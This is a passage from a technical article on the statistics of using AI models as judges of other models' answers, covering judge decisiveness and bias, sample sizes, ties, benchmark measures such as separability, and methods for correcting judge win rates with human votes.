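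Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tried picking only the prompts with the largest differences between answers, but this worked less well than choosing one prompt from each group. They suspect that the most extreme prompts don't represent the rest. If so, sharper evidence was again useful only when it reflected the whole comparison.

### Verdicts and votes on the same answers

Han and Kim tested the benefit directly, using their five judges' verdicts and the human votes on the same 4,000 Arena comparisons. These cover 33 pairs of models, with about 121 comparisons per pair. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting these verdicts, but they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results.

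People clearly preferred one model in 23 of the 33 pairs. For each of these, Han and Kim drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 and 100 of the judge's verdicts and recorded the smallest size at which at least 95% of the samples favoured the same model as the full set of human votes. They did the same with samples of the human votes. The middle columns of the table show how many pairs reached this standard at each size. The last column shows how many pairs had a statistically significant preference in the judge's full set of verdicts, and how many of those preferences matched people's.

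| Source | τ with human ranking | 25 | 50 | 100 | Never | Right, out of clear results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 7 of 14 |
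| Majority of the five judges | 0.778 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 20 of 21 |

By the formula above, and ignoring ties, 25 verdicts are enough when the win rate is about 66% or higher. Haiku and Flash-Lite apparently reached that level on 22 of the 23 pairs, and people reached it on only 15.

Even with 100 verdicts, the other three judges failed to recover the human preference reliably on 26% to 70% of the pairs. The last column divides these failures into two kinds. In the first, the judge has no clear preference because its bias has roughly cancelled out the human preference, leaving a win rate near one half. In the second, the bias has reversed the preference, so the judge clearly prefers the wrong model. Opus had six failures of the first kind and two of the second. Luna had nine and seven, so it was right on only half of the pairs where it reached a clear result.

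The judges' biases toward particular companies' models also changed their rankings. People ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, but Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, judges from the same company, both ranked it fourth. Luna ranked 15 of the 36 pairs of models in the opposite order from people, while Haiku and Flash-Lite each reversed only two.

Agreement on single comparisons was low for every judge. Han and Kim measured it with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the five judges ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. Flash-Lite ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, though its κ was only 0.30. Judges with higher κ still ranked the models better. Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8 despite weak agreement, but it was 0.67.

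Opus and Sonnet, the more capable judges, matched the voters less well than the cheaper Haiku did. Larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but the study didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a company whose customers need correct answers might prefer the judge that disagrees with the voters.

The human preferences in this study are also estimates. With about 121 votes per pair, a human win rate has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Han and Kim kept only the 23 pairs with a clear preference, so few of those preferences are likely to be in the wrong direction. But the ten pairs they left out include the closest ones, where a judge's small-sample advantage would help most and its bias would do the most harm.

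The test is also slightly unfair to the judges, because it checks small samples of human votes against the votes they were drawn from. The samples would probably agree less well with a fresh set of votes, so Haiku's and Flash-Lite's real advantage may be larger than the table shows. However, each verdict took two responses from the judge, one for each order of the answers, so 25 verdicts required 50 responses.

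However, all the judging in the study, about 60,000 responses, cost only around $157, so an evaluator with plenty of prompts can make up for an indecisive judge by collecting more verdicts. A decisive judge saves much only when prompts are scarce, as they are for the company with 25, or when the candidate models' answers are expensive to produce. Choosing a judge with a small bias matters in every case, because collecting more verdicts can't make up for a large bias.

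### What a second judge adds

An evaluator without human votes might repeat the comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. They counted a result as confirmed when two judges both clearly preferred the same model. On average, 90% of confirmed results matched people's preferences, compared with 80% of results from single judges.

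The whole improvement came from catching Luna's mistakes. When Luna and either of the other judges agreed, they were right on seven of eight pairs, whereas Luna alone was right on seven of 14. However, only eight of the 23 pairs (35%) had a confirmed result. Haiku and Flash-Lite confirmed each other on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong, so they were right on 22, as each had been alone.

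A second judge can therefore expose an unreliable one, but two judges that share a bias will confirm each other's mistakes. When two judges agree, an evaluator can't tell whether both are reliable or whether one is a judge like Luna that happened to be right. In the model above, a second judge helps to the extent that its *b* is independent of the first judge's. Frequent disagreement between two judges is a useful warning. It doesn't reveal which judge is at fault, but a small set of human votes would.

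Adding judges runs into the same limit as adding verdicts. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models to label sentence pairs, for example by whether one sentence follows from the other. Many people had labelled the same pairs, so the researchers could measure how closely the models' combined labels matched the spread of the human labels. Depending on the task, the 32 judges matched it about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar judges would match it no better than four people would.

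For panels of five or seven judges, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. These were labelling tasks with a few fixed categories, so the numbers may not carry over to comparing two models' answers. But Han and Kim's results also suggest that the choice of judges makes some difference. The majority vote of their five judges got 20 pairs right, two fewer than Haiku and Flash-Lite each got alone.

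## How sharp win rates hide close calls

When people are almost evenly split between two models, a judge with α = 3 nearly doubles the preferred model's lead. This does no harm when the company only needs to know which model people prefer, such as when it chooses between two equally priced models.

Other decisions depend on the size of the preference. The company may have to pay more for A, accept slower answers or replace a model that already works. A developer may want to report how much a new version improves on the old one. In these cases an exaggerated win rate can lead to the wrong decision even when it ranks the two models correctly.

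### What a wrong choice costs

The expected loss of a decision is the probability of a mistake multiplied by its cost. Suppose the company handles 100,000 requests a month and gains $1 each time a customer gets the answer they prefer. If people prefer A 52% of the time, choosing B satisfies 48,000 customers instead of 52,000, so the mistake costs $4,000 a month. For a human win rate *h*, the cost is $100,000 × (2*h* − 1).

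The table combines these costs with the chances of picking the wrong model based on 25 human votes or 25 verdicts from an α = 3 judge with no judge bias.

| Human win rate | Monthly cost of picking B | Expected loss with 25 votes | Expected loss with 25 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | $4,000 | $1,680 | $1,410 |
| 55% | $10,000 | $3,060 | $1,720 |
| 60% | $20,000 | $3,080 | $560 |
| 80% | $60,000 | $20 | almost $0 |

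Mistakes are most common at 52%, but they also do the least harm there. The decisive judge has a lower expected loss than human votes in every row, so its exaggeration helps with this kind of choice.

Now suppose A costs $10,000 a month more than B. At a human win rate of 52%, A's better answers are worth only $4,000 a month, so a company that buys A loses $6,000 a month, even though it correctly identified A as the preferred model. Buying A pays off only if people prefer it more than 55% of the time.

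### Decisions with a threshold

A team in this position might decide to switch from B to A if A's win rate is at least 55%. The judge reports 57%, so the team switches. But if the judge has an α of 3, that 57% corresponds to a human win rate of about 53.7%. A's better answers are then worth about $7,500 a month, $2,500 less than they cost.

The team should have first used the Beta curve to convert its threshold to the judge's scale. For this judge, a human win rate of 55% corresponds to a judge win rate of 59.3%, so 57% is too low to justify switching.

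| Judge's α | Judge win rate that matches a human 55% | Human win rate behind a reading of 57% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 53.7% |
| 5.49 | 62.7% | 52.7% |

An indecisive judge causes the opposite mistake. With the lowest α in Gera and colleagues' study, a human win rate of 55% becomes 53.6%, so a team that requires 55% from the judge before switching would miss some worthwhile switches.

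More verdicts make the wrong switch more likely. If the α = 3 judge's long-run win rate is 57%, a sample of 100 verdicts reaches the 55% threshold about 70% of the time, and one of 1,000 reaches it about 90% of the time. With the correct threshold of 59.3%, 1,000 verdicts would trigger the switch only about 7% of the time.

The exaggeration doesn't lose any information. It turns human win rates of 53.7% and 55% into 57% and 59.3%, which widens the gap from 1.3 points to 2.3 and makes the two rates easier to tell apart. The harm comes from treating the judge's percentage as a human win rate. Finding the right cut-off for the judge's percentage isn't easy, though, because the fitted α mostly describes lopsided pairs, and judge bias also moves the cut-off. A bias of 0.1 in log-odds shifts a win rate near one half by 2.5 points, which is more than the 2.3-point gap.

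### Significant results from small differences

Evaluators often call a preference statistically significant if the win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. The sample size at which a long-run win rate *w* sits exactly on that line is

*n* = 3.84 × *w*(1 − *w*)/(*w* − ½)².

For a human win rate of 52%, this is about 2,400 votes. The α = 3 judge's win rate for the same pair is 53.75%, which needs only about 680 verdicts. (At these sample sizes, chance still keeps about half of all results below the line.)

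A significant result from 680 verdicts would have the right direction, since people do prefer A. But someone used to human evaluations knows that 680 human votes are usually too few to detect a 52% preference, and may wrongly conclude that the preference is larger.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two ways a statistically significant result can mislead. It can get the direction of an effect wrong (a sign error) or overstate its size (a magnitude error). In one example, a study of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else. The eight-point difference was significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points, but earlier research on birth ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under one point. Even if the real difference were a full point, significant results from a study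 of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

In Gelman and Carlin's account, the exaggeration comes from noise and selection. Estimates are right on average, but in a small study only the unusually large ones reach significance. A decisive judge adds a second exaggeration that isn't due to chance. The next table shows their calculation for a pair of models with a human win rate of 52%, using the bell-curve approximation. The last column compares the average statistically significant lead over 50% with the true human lead of two points.

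| Evidence | Chance of a significant result | Wrong direction, if significant | Lead overstated, if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human votes | 7% | 13% | 5.9 times |
| 100 verdicts, α = 3 | 12% | 3% | 6.1 times |
| 1,000 human votes | 24% | 0.3% | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 verdicts, α = 3 | 66% | almost 0% | 2.3 times |
| 10,000 human votes | 98% | almost 0% | 1.0 times |
| 10,000 verdicts, α = 3 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 1.9 times |

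The judge makes fewer sign errors than the same number of human votes, but its magnitude errors are slightly larger even in small samples. With 100 comparisons, a win rate must be about 60% or more to count as significant, so significant results from either source greatly exaggerate the difference between the models. As the sample grows, the exaggeration in the human votes disappears, while the judge's settles at a factor of 1.9.

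### What happens to the ties

How ties are counted can change the size of a lead as much as a decisive judge does. Suppose a judge compares A and B on 100 prompts and returns 18 wins for A, 12 wins for B and 70 ties. Leaving out the ties gives A a win rate of 18/30, or 60%. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives A (18 + 35)/100, or 53%. A team that requires a 55% win rate to switch to A would therefore switch only if it left out the ties.

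Both methods always put the same model ahead, because each gives A a win rate above one half whenever A has more wins than B. The rates differ in size because the 60% covers only the prompts on which the judge had a preference, while the 53% covers all the requests the company will pay for. Across all requests, A leads by only six wins per 100 prompts. If customers wouldn't care either on the prompts the judge called ties, the 53% is the figure to compare with the price.

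Neither method adds evidence, because the lead of 18 to 12 is about 1.1 standard errors under both. An evaluator who takes the 60% win rate from the 30 decided prompts but uses all 100 prompts as the sample size would get 2.0 standard errors and wrongly call the result significant.

Published human win rates often leave out ties too. Han and Kim removed ties from their Arena data, and about 27% of the votes at that stage were ties or "both are bad". Suppose A wins 60% of the votes that pick a winner. Counting the other 27% of votes as half a win each lowers A's win rate to 57.3%. An evaluator who compares the 60% with a judge's win rate should leave out the judge's ties as well, or the judge will look less decisive than it is. Han and Kim's five judges tied on 12% to 22% of comparisons.

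Two models can tie often without being close in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored answers separately and gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the same answers directly, it called only 3.9% of the pairs ties. The reference labels favoured one answer in 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, and direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 94.1% where the labels were far apart, so separate scoring had hidden some large differences. But direct comparison also picked a clear winner in almost every pair where the labels were close, and its accuracy there was only 66.3%.

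### Why validation misses close calls

Evaluators usually validate a judge by checking whether it ranks a set of models in the same order as people do. A judge can pass this test even if it can't separate close models. For example, suppose 20 models fall into five tiers of four, with large gaps between tiers and tiny gaps within them. A judge that always gets the tiers right and guesses at random within them would correctly order all 160 pairs from different tiers and about 15 of the 30 pairs from the same tier. Its τ would be about (175 − 15)/190, or 0.84, which is higher than that of the best set-up in Gera and colleagues' study.

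Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found this problem in the metrics researchers used before AI judges. They took two sets of summarising systems, 16 in one and 25 in the other, with human ratings of 100 summaries per system. They calculated τ using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores. For BERTScore, τ was 0.77 over all pairs in the first set, but 0.42 over the closest 20%.

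The results for ROUGE were worse. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found that a new system typically beat the previous best by about 0.5 ROUGE points. On pairs that close, ROUGE was almost no better than guessing, with a τ of 0.08 in the first set and 0.0 in the second, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. Researchers were using ROUGE to report small differences after validating it on large ones.

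These estimates are uncertain. The closest 20% of pairs among 16 systems is only 24 pairs. Wei and Jia's work suggests that 100 rated summaries may not be enough for people to rank close systems reliably either, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the human ratings.

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on 18 candidate models. They reduced this problem by including only pairs of models whose Chatbot Arena ratings had non-overlapping 95% intervals, so people had a clear preference in each pair. The best combinations of judge and prompts had a rank correlation with people above 0.9, but for nearly every judge, agreement dropped sharply as the gap between models narrowed. With GPT-4o as the judge and prompts from the AlpacaEval set, the rank correlation τ fell by about 0.25 on pairs within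 roughly 40 rating points of each other.

A 40-point gap corresponds to a human win rate of about 56%, close to the threshold in the switching example. If τ drops by 0.25, the judge puts 12 or 13 more pairs out of every 100 in the wrong order. So a high overall correlation would have made the team too confident even about which model was better, let alone by how much.

Deutsch and colleagues select pairs by the metric's scores, while Gao and colleagues select them by human ratings. The first method suits an evaluator who has no human votes and can see only the judge's win rate. But the same cut-off selects different pairs for different judges. If α is 3, a judge's win rate between 45% and 55% corresponds to a human win rate between about 47% and 53%, so a decisive judge is tested on harder pairs than an indecisive one. Selecting by human preference gives every judge the same pairs.

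### Benchmarks that reward sharpness

Some measures of benchmark quality treat sharp results as an advantage. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena Hard, the set of 500 prompts that Gera and colleagues later used. One of their three new measures is separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. To find the intervals, they repeatedly resample the judge's verdicts and recalculate each model's score.

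The separability calculation doesn't use human votes, so a judge can raise its separability by exaggerating. Suppose people prefer one model to a fixed reference model 52% of the time and another 58% of the time. With 500 votes each, the intervals overlap (47.6% to 56.4% and 53.7% to 62.3%). An α = 3 judge turns the win rates into 53.7% and 64.7%, and the intervals no longer overlap (49.4% to 58.1% and 60.6% to 68.9%). A judge that simply preferred longer answers could also achieve high separability if the models wrote answers of different lengths.

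With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Arena Hard confidently separated 166 of the 190 pairs among 20 models (87.4%), compared with 163 (85.8%) for Chatbot Arena's human votes. The judge therefore separated at least three pairs that the human votes did not. Li and colleagues count this as a strength of the benchmark, but it could equally mean that the judge exaggerates the differences between models, and separability alone can't distinguish the two.

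Separability also rises with the number of comparisons, even if the gaps between models stay the same. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports separability of 84.4% for its benchmark and 80% for Arena Hard, and cites this as evidence that its benchmark differentiates models better. Chatbot Arena scored 100% in the same comparison, which the paper attributes partly to Chatbot Arena's larger number of votes.

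Li and colleagues' other two measures do use human votes. One of them, agreement with confidence, gives a pair of models 1 point if the benchmark and the votes both clearly favor the same model, −1 if they clearly favor different ones, and 0 if either shows no clear winner. When the votes show no clear winner, a judge that confidently picks one therefore scores 0, the same as a judge that correctly reports no clear difference.

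The third measure applies the Brier score, where lower is better, to pairs of models. Resampling gives a probability that one model outranks the other, and the score compares that probability with the human ranking. A judge that gives the wrong model a 99% probability of ranking higher scores 0.98, while one that gives it 60% scores 0.36.

| Judge | Separability | Rank correlation with people | Brier score |
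|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.4% | 0.932 | 0.069 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 0.770 | 0.170 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 0.952 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.6% | 0.705 | 0.196 |

Llama and Gemini separated almost the same share of pairs, but Llama's Brier score was three times as high and not far below the 0.25 that a judge would get by always answering 50%. Anyone choosing a judge by separability would also have preferred Claude to Gemini, although Gemini's ranking of the models was much closer to people's.

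But the Brier score doesn't detect an exaggerated lead if the direction is right. If people prefer A 52% of the time, a judge whose results give 99% confidence that A ranks higher gets an almost perfect score. The score uses statistical confidence, which depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the difference between models, although Li and colleagues describe it as reflecting how well a benchmark quantifies that size. Checking the size requires comparing the judge's win rates with human ones, as α does.

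Arena Hard's scoring can put one model ahead even when both win the same number of prompts. The judge rates each preference as slight or strong, and a strong one counts three times. Suppose A and B win 50 prompts each, but 12 of A's wins are strong and only four of B's are. A then has 74 points to B's 58, or 56% of the total. This weighting may be reasonable if people also care more about the prompts with strong preferences, but the score is no longer the share of prompts on which A is better.

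*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scoring also makes a ranking look more certain than the judgments behind it. In the study, four judges rated answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. On average, the ratings left about 55% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained. After conversion to Arena-style ratings, a similar analysis for GPT-4o-mini explained almost all of the variation. Averaging should produce some of this improvement, because noise in single verdicts cancels out over 500 prompts. The narrow intervals show that the ranking would be similar with other prompts of the same kind, but they don't show whether the judge followed the stated criteria.

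### When close calls matter little

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that evaluators worry too much about close pairs. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by the gap in strength between the two items. If A should win 52% of the time, that gap is 0.08, so a verdict for B is hardly evidence of an error. If A should win 95% of the time, the gap is 2.94, and a verdict for B is strong evidence of an error. Mistakes on distant pairs therefore damage a ranking far more than mistakes on close ones.

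Brocai and Becker tested six judges on two collections of 200 texts, one of school reading passages and one of student essays. Each judge compared pairs of texts in both orders, and they recorded how often it chose the same text both times. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini did so for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample.

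One small judge, Gemma-3-4B, was consistent on only 9% of the closest pairs of reading passages, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human one. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 72% of those pairs, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69. People, rather than candidate models, wrote the passages, so these numbers may not apply to AI leaderboards, but the argument about rankings doesn't depend on who wrote them.

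The results also suggest a simple way to spot close calls, which is to reverse the order of the two answers. If the winner often changes, the answers are probably close for that judge. Evaluators usually record such cases as ties, so leaving out ties discards this evidence and also makes the lead look larger.

Brocai and Becker's argument supports the earlier calculation of expected loss, since confusing two nearly equal models does little harm in a long ranking or a choice between equally priced models. It is less reassuring for a company with only two candidates, because a judge's success at separating other models that are further apart doesn't establish which of the two is better. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and leaderboards fill with models of similar strength.

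Small mistakes can also add up. Deutsch and colleagues point out that a developer who repeatedly keeps the version with the better score should still make progress on average, even if some of the improvements aren't real. But this only works if the mistakes are random. If the judge favors longer answers, for example, the developer can accept a slightly longer and slightly worse version at each close call, and after 20 such choices the model may be noticeably worse even though no single choice did much harm.

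## Correcting a judge's win rates with human votes

A company deciding whether A is worth its higher price needs to know what share of people prefer A, and a decisive judge's win rate overstates that share. With human votes, the company can estimate the human win rate from the judge's. The table lists four ways to do this, where *w* is the judge's win rate for A and *h* is the human win rate.

| Correction | Estimate of *h* | Human votes required |
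|---|---|---|
| Inverse Beta curve | The value at which F(*h*; α) = *w* | On many other pairs of models |
| Log-odds line | Log-odds of *h* = (log-odds of *w* − *b*)/*k* | On many other pairs of models |
| Error-rate correction | (*w* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) | On the pair itself |
| Difference estimator | *w* + average of (vote − verdict) | On a random sample of the pair's own prompts |

### Reading the Beta curve backwards

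Gera and colleagues' curve predicts the judge's win rate from the human one. A spreadsheet's inverse Beta function can reverse the calculation, giving the human win rate that would produce the judge's. A judge's win rate of 90% corresponds to a human win rate of about 80% if α is 2, and about 75% if α is 3.

The evaluator needs a value of α for the exact set-up, including the answer format, because a 90% from GPT-4o would mean about 79% with numeric ratings and 69% with verbal ones.

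The correction also assumes that the new pair lies on the curve, so it leaves any judge bias in the estimate and never changes which model has the higher win rate.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge's win rate is near 100%. With α = 3, 98 wins out of 100 become 86%, 99 become 89%, and 100 stay at 100%, so the last verdict moves the estimate by 11 points. Near 50%, the correction shrinks sampling error. A judge's win rate of 60% from 1,000 verdicts has a standard error of 1.5 points, which falls to about 0.8 points on the human scale. That figure leaves out the uncertainty in α and the judge's bias on that pair of models, both of which may be larger.

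### A line on the log-odds scale

The log-odds line is the model of decisiveness and bias used earlier for small samples, solved for the human win rate:

ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)) = [ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)) − *b*]/*k*.

With *k* = 2 and *b* = 0, a judge's win rate of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes a human win rate of 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The Beta curve with α = 3 gives the same result.

Dividing by *k* never moves a win rate across 50%, so only *b* can change the choice. If the judge's win rate for A is 55% and *b* is zero, the corrected figure is 52.5%. If *b* is 0.5, the judge's bias towards A is larger than A's lead, and the corrected figure is 46%.

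Finding *b* is hard. Using one value for every pair makes sense only if the labels A and B mean something, such as new version and old version, because swapping the labels reverses the sign of *b*. Estimating *b* freely from votes on the pair itself doesn't help either, because the calculation requires *h*, and an evaluator who already knows *h* doesn't need the judge. The correction is therefore useful only if something other than those votes predicts the judge's lean.

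Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, predict *b* from features of the answers, such as length and formatting. Their method, ANCHOR, estimates the strength of a new model that judges have compared with older ones but people haven't. It first estimates the older models' strengths by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to old human votes. Holding those strengths fixed, it fits each judge's old verdicts with a sensitivity *k* and a neural network that gives each answer a bonus or penalty for its features. The *b* for a comparison is the difference between the two answers' bonuses or penalties. ANCHOR then finds the strength that best explains the verdicts on the new model, and adjusts the result for errors in the earlier steps. On Chatbot Arena data, it placed models more accurately than the competing methods.

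ANCHOR assumes that each judge's sensitivity and bonuses stay the same for the new model. The new model's answers must also resemble answers in the old data. If it writes longer answers than any earlier model did, the old verdicts don't show how such length affects the judge's verdicts. The method also doesn't account for favouritism that the measured features don't explain, so if most judges favour a model for some other reason, as they seemed to favour Athene-70B, the estimate will be too high.

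More verdicts also can't determine how large a preference is. Suppose the judge's verdicts put the new model 0.8 ahead of an old one in log-odds, after removing *b*. The human win rate is 59.9% if *k* is 2 and 62.2% if *k* is 1.6. Extra verdicts make the 0.8 more precise but don't help estimate *k*, because doubling every model's strength and halving *k* would produce the same verdicts. Only human votes can determine *k*. Zhou and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in a nonzero gap between two models therefore has a floor that depends on the number of old human votes. When two models are equally strong, the gap is zero whatever *k* is, so more verdicts keep making the estimate more precise.

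Correcting for a feature can do harm if people like the feature too. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tried removing the effect of length on a set of summaries where people had scored the longer ones higher, and the corrected judge was worse at finding the best summaries. On a set of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the correction also reduced the share of the top two answers that the method found, from 58% to 52%. An evaluator should remove only the part of the judge's preference that people don't share, and needs human votes to know how large that part is.

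### When the error-rate correction goes the wrong way

Rogan and Gladen devised the error-rate correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. As before, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the judge's accuracy on prompts where people prefer A and B respectively. If both are 75% and the judge's win rate for A is 65%, the corrected win rate is (0.65 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.40/0.50, or 80%.

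When the two rates are equal, the correction always moves the win rate away from one half, because it assumes that random errors have pulled it inwards. For a decisive judge that is the wrong direction. Suppose an evaluator pools votes over many other pairs, finds that both rates are 75%, and then gets a judge win rate of 90% on a new pair. The corrected figure is

(0.90 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 1.3,

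or a human win rate of 130%. Less extreme readings are more dangerous because the result looks possible. A judge's 70% becomes 90%, although with α = 3 the human win rate behind it would be about 61%.

Typical agreement rates are low enough to cause this. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of 39,716 Arena votes that picked a winner. If an evaluator used 68.3% for both rates, the correction would turn every judge win rate above 68.3% into a human win rate above 100%.

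Measuring the error rates on the pair itself avoids the problem, because they then show which model the judge's errors favour. For the earlier judge that follows a cue, *q*₁ is 0.98, *q*₀ is 0.40, and the win rate for A is 90.4%. The correction gives 0.304/0.38, which equals the human win rate of 80%.

This judge agrees with people on 86.4% of prompts. If the evaluator pooled many pairs like this one, with the labels A and B assigned at random, *q*₁ and *q*₀ would both come out at 86.4%. That would hide the difference between them, and the corrected win rate would be 105%.

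On the pair itself, the formula only rearranges the count of the judge's wins. It holds whether the judge's disagreements with voters are mistakes or the voters were in the minority. A decisive judge can make the denominator small, which magnifies every error in the estimated rates. If the judge picks A every time, *q*₁ = 1 and *q*₀ = 0, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

### How many votes the error-rate correction needs

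With unlimited verdicts, the only uncertainty comes from the human votes used to measure the error rates. If *m*₁ of those votes favour A and *m*₀ favour B, the variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

[(1 − *h*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *h*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁]/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

With the cue-following judge and 200 votes on the pair, this gives a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for the 200 votes alone.

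Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which about 200 human labels produce a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in that example has *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, and its win rate is 30%. With those numbers, the corrected win rate is exactly zero, so the interval can extend only upward. If the judge's win rate were 50%, 200 labels split equally between the two kinds would give an interval about 21 points wide.

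Their test on Chatbot Arena gave intervals of about that size. They estimated the win rates of six older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, against randomly chosen opponents, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 trials, they used a random 10% of the human votes to measure the error rates and the other 90% to check the result. The correction brought the average error close to zero for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 0.178 to 0.267 wide. Even the narrowest, if centred on 55%, would run from about 46% to 64%, so it couldn't show which model people preferred.

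With so much noise, the correction can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues recorded how often each method ranked all six models in the same order as the human votes.

| Judge | Share of votes used for correction | Correct order, uncorrected | Correct order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

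GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so the correction mostly added noise. With four times as many votes, correcting improved its ranking. (The uncorrected figure fell from 86% to 61% in that test, presumably because fewer comparisons remained to rank the models with.)

Human votes can also be counted directly, without the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human votes alone. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are equal, both must exceed 85.4%, even when the models are evenly matched. If both are 90%, the judge helps when the human win rate is between 17% and 83%.

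Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B. None did well enough for its corrected win rate to beat an estimate from human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini did well enough when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Lee and colleagues expect better judges to succeed more often, although disagreement among Arena's voters limits how often any judge can match individual votes.

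### Adding the average gap

The difference estimator subtracts the gap between the judge's and humans' win rates on a small random sample from the judge's win rate on all prompts. Suppose a judge compares A and B on 10,000 prompts and prefers A on 68% of them. People vote on a random 100 of those prompts. On these, the judge picks A 70 times and people pick A 62 times, so the judge's win rate is eight points too high. The corrected win rate is 68 − 8, or 60%.

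This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining a few reliable labels with many machine predictions. It gives the right answer on average whatever mistakes the judge makes, so the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the judge is decisive, biased or both.

The labelled prompts have to be a random sample of all the prompts. If people vote only on prompts that looked difficult, the gap will describe only difficult prompts. Choosing what to label next based on earlier votes also makes the usual calculation invalid. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose which pairs of models to compare next.

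The difference estimator can be noisier than the votes alone. When a vote and a verdict disagree, their difference is a full point in one direction or the other, and a judge that often disagrees with voters makes the average gap hard to measure. A tuned version reduces this noise by giving the judge only partial weight:

estimate = human win rate on the labelled prompts + λ × (judge's win rate on all prompts − judge's win rate on the labelled prompts).

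The estimate uses only the votes when λ is 0 and is the ordinary difference estimator when λ is 1. The best value depends on how strongly votes and verdicts correlate across prompts. With λ = 0.33, the example gives 62% + 0.33 × (68% − 70%), or 61.3%. The estimate is below 62% because, by the judge's verdicts, A did slightly better on the 100 labelled prompts than on the rest.

The table compares the methods' standard errors for 100 human votes and unlimited judge verdicts, assuming that people prefer A 60% of the time, the judge prefers A 68% of the time, and votes and verdicts agree 68% of the time.

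| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human votes alone | 4.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | About 15 points |
| Difference estimator | 5.6 points |
| Tuned difference estimator (λ = 0.33) | 4.6 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that part of this ordering holds generally. If the labelled prompts are a random sample of the same data, the difference estimator always has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. They also prove that the tuned version makes the best possible use of yes-or-no verdicts.

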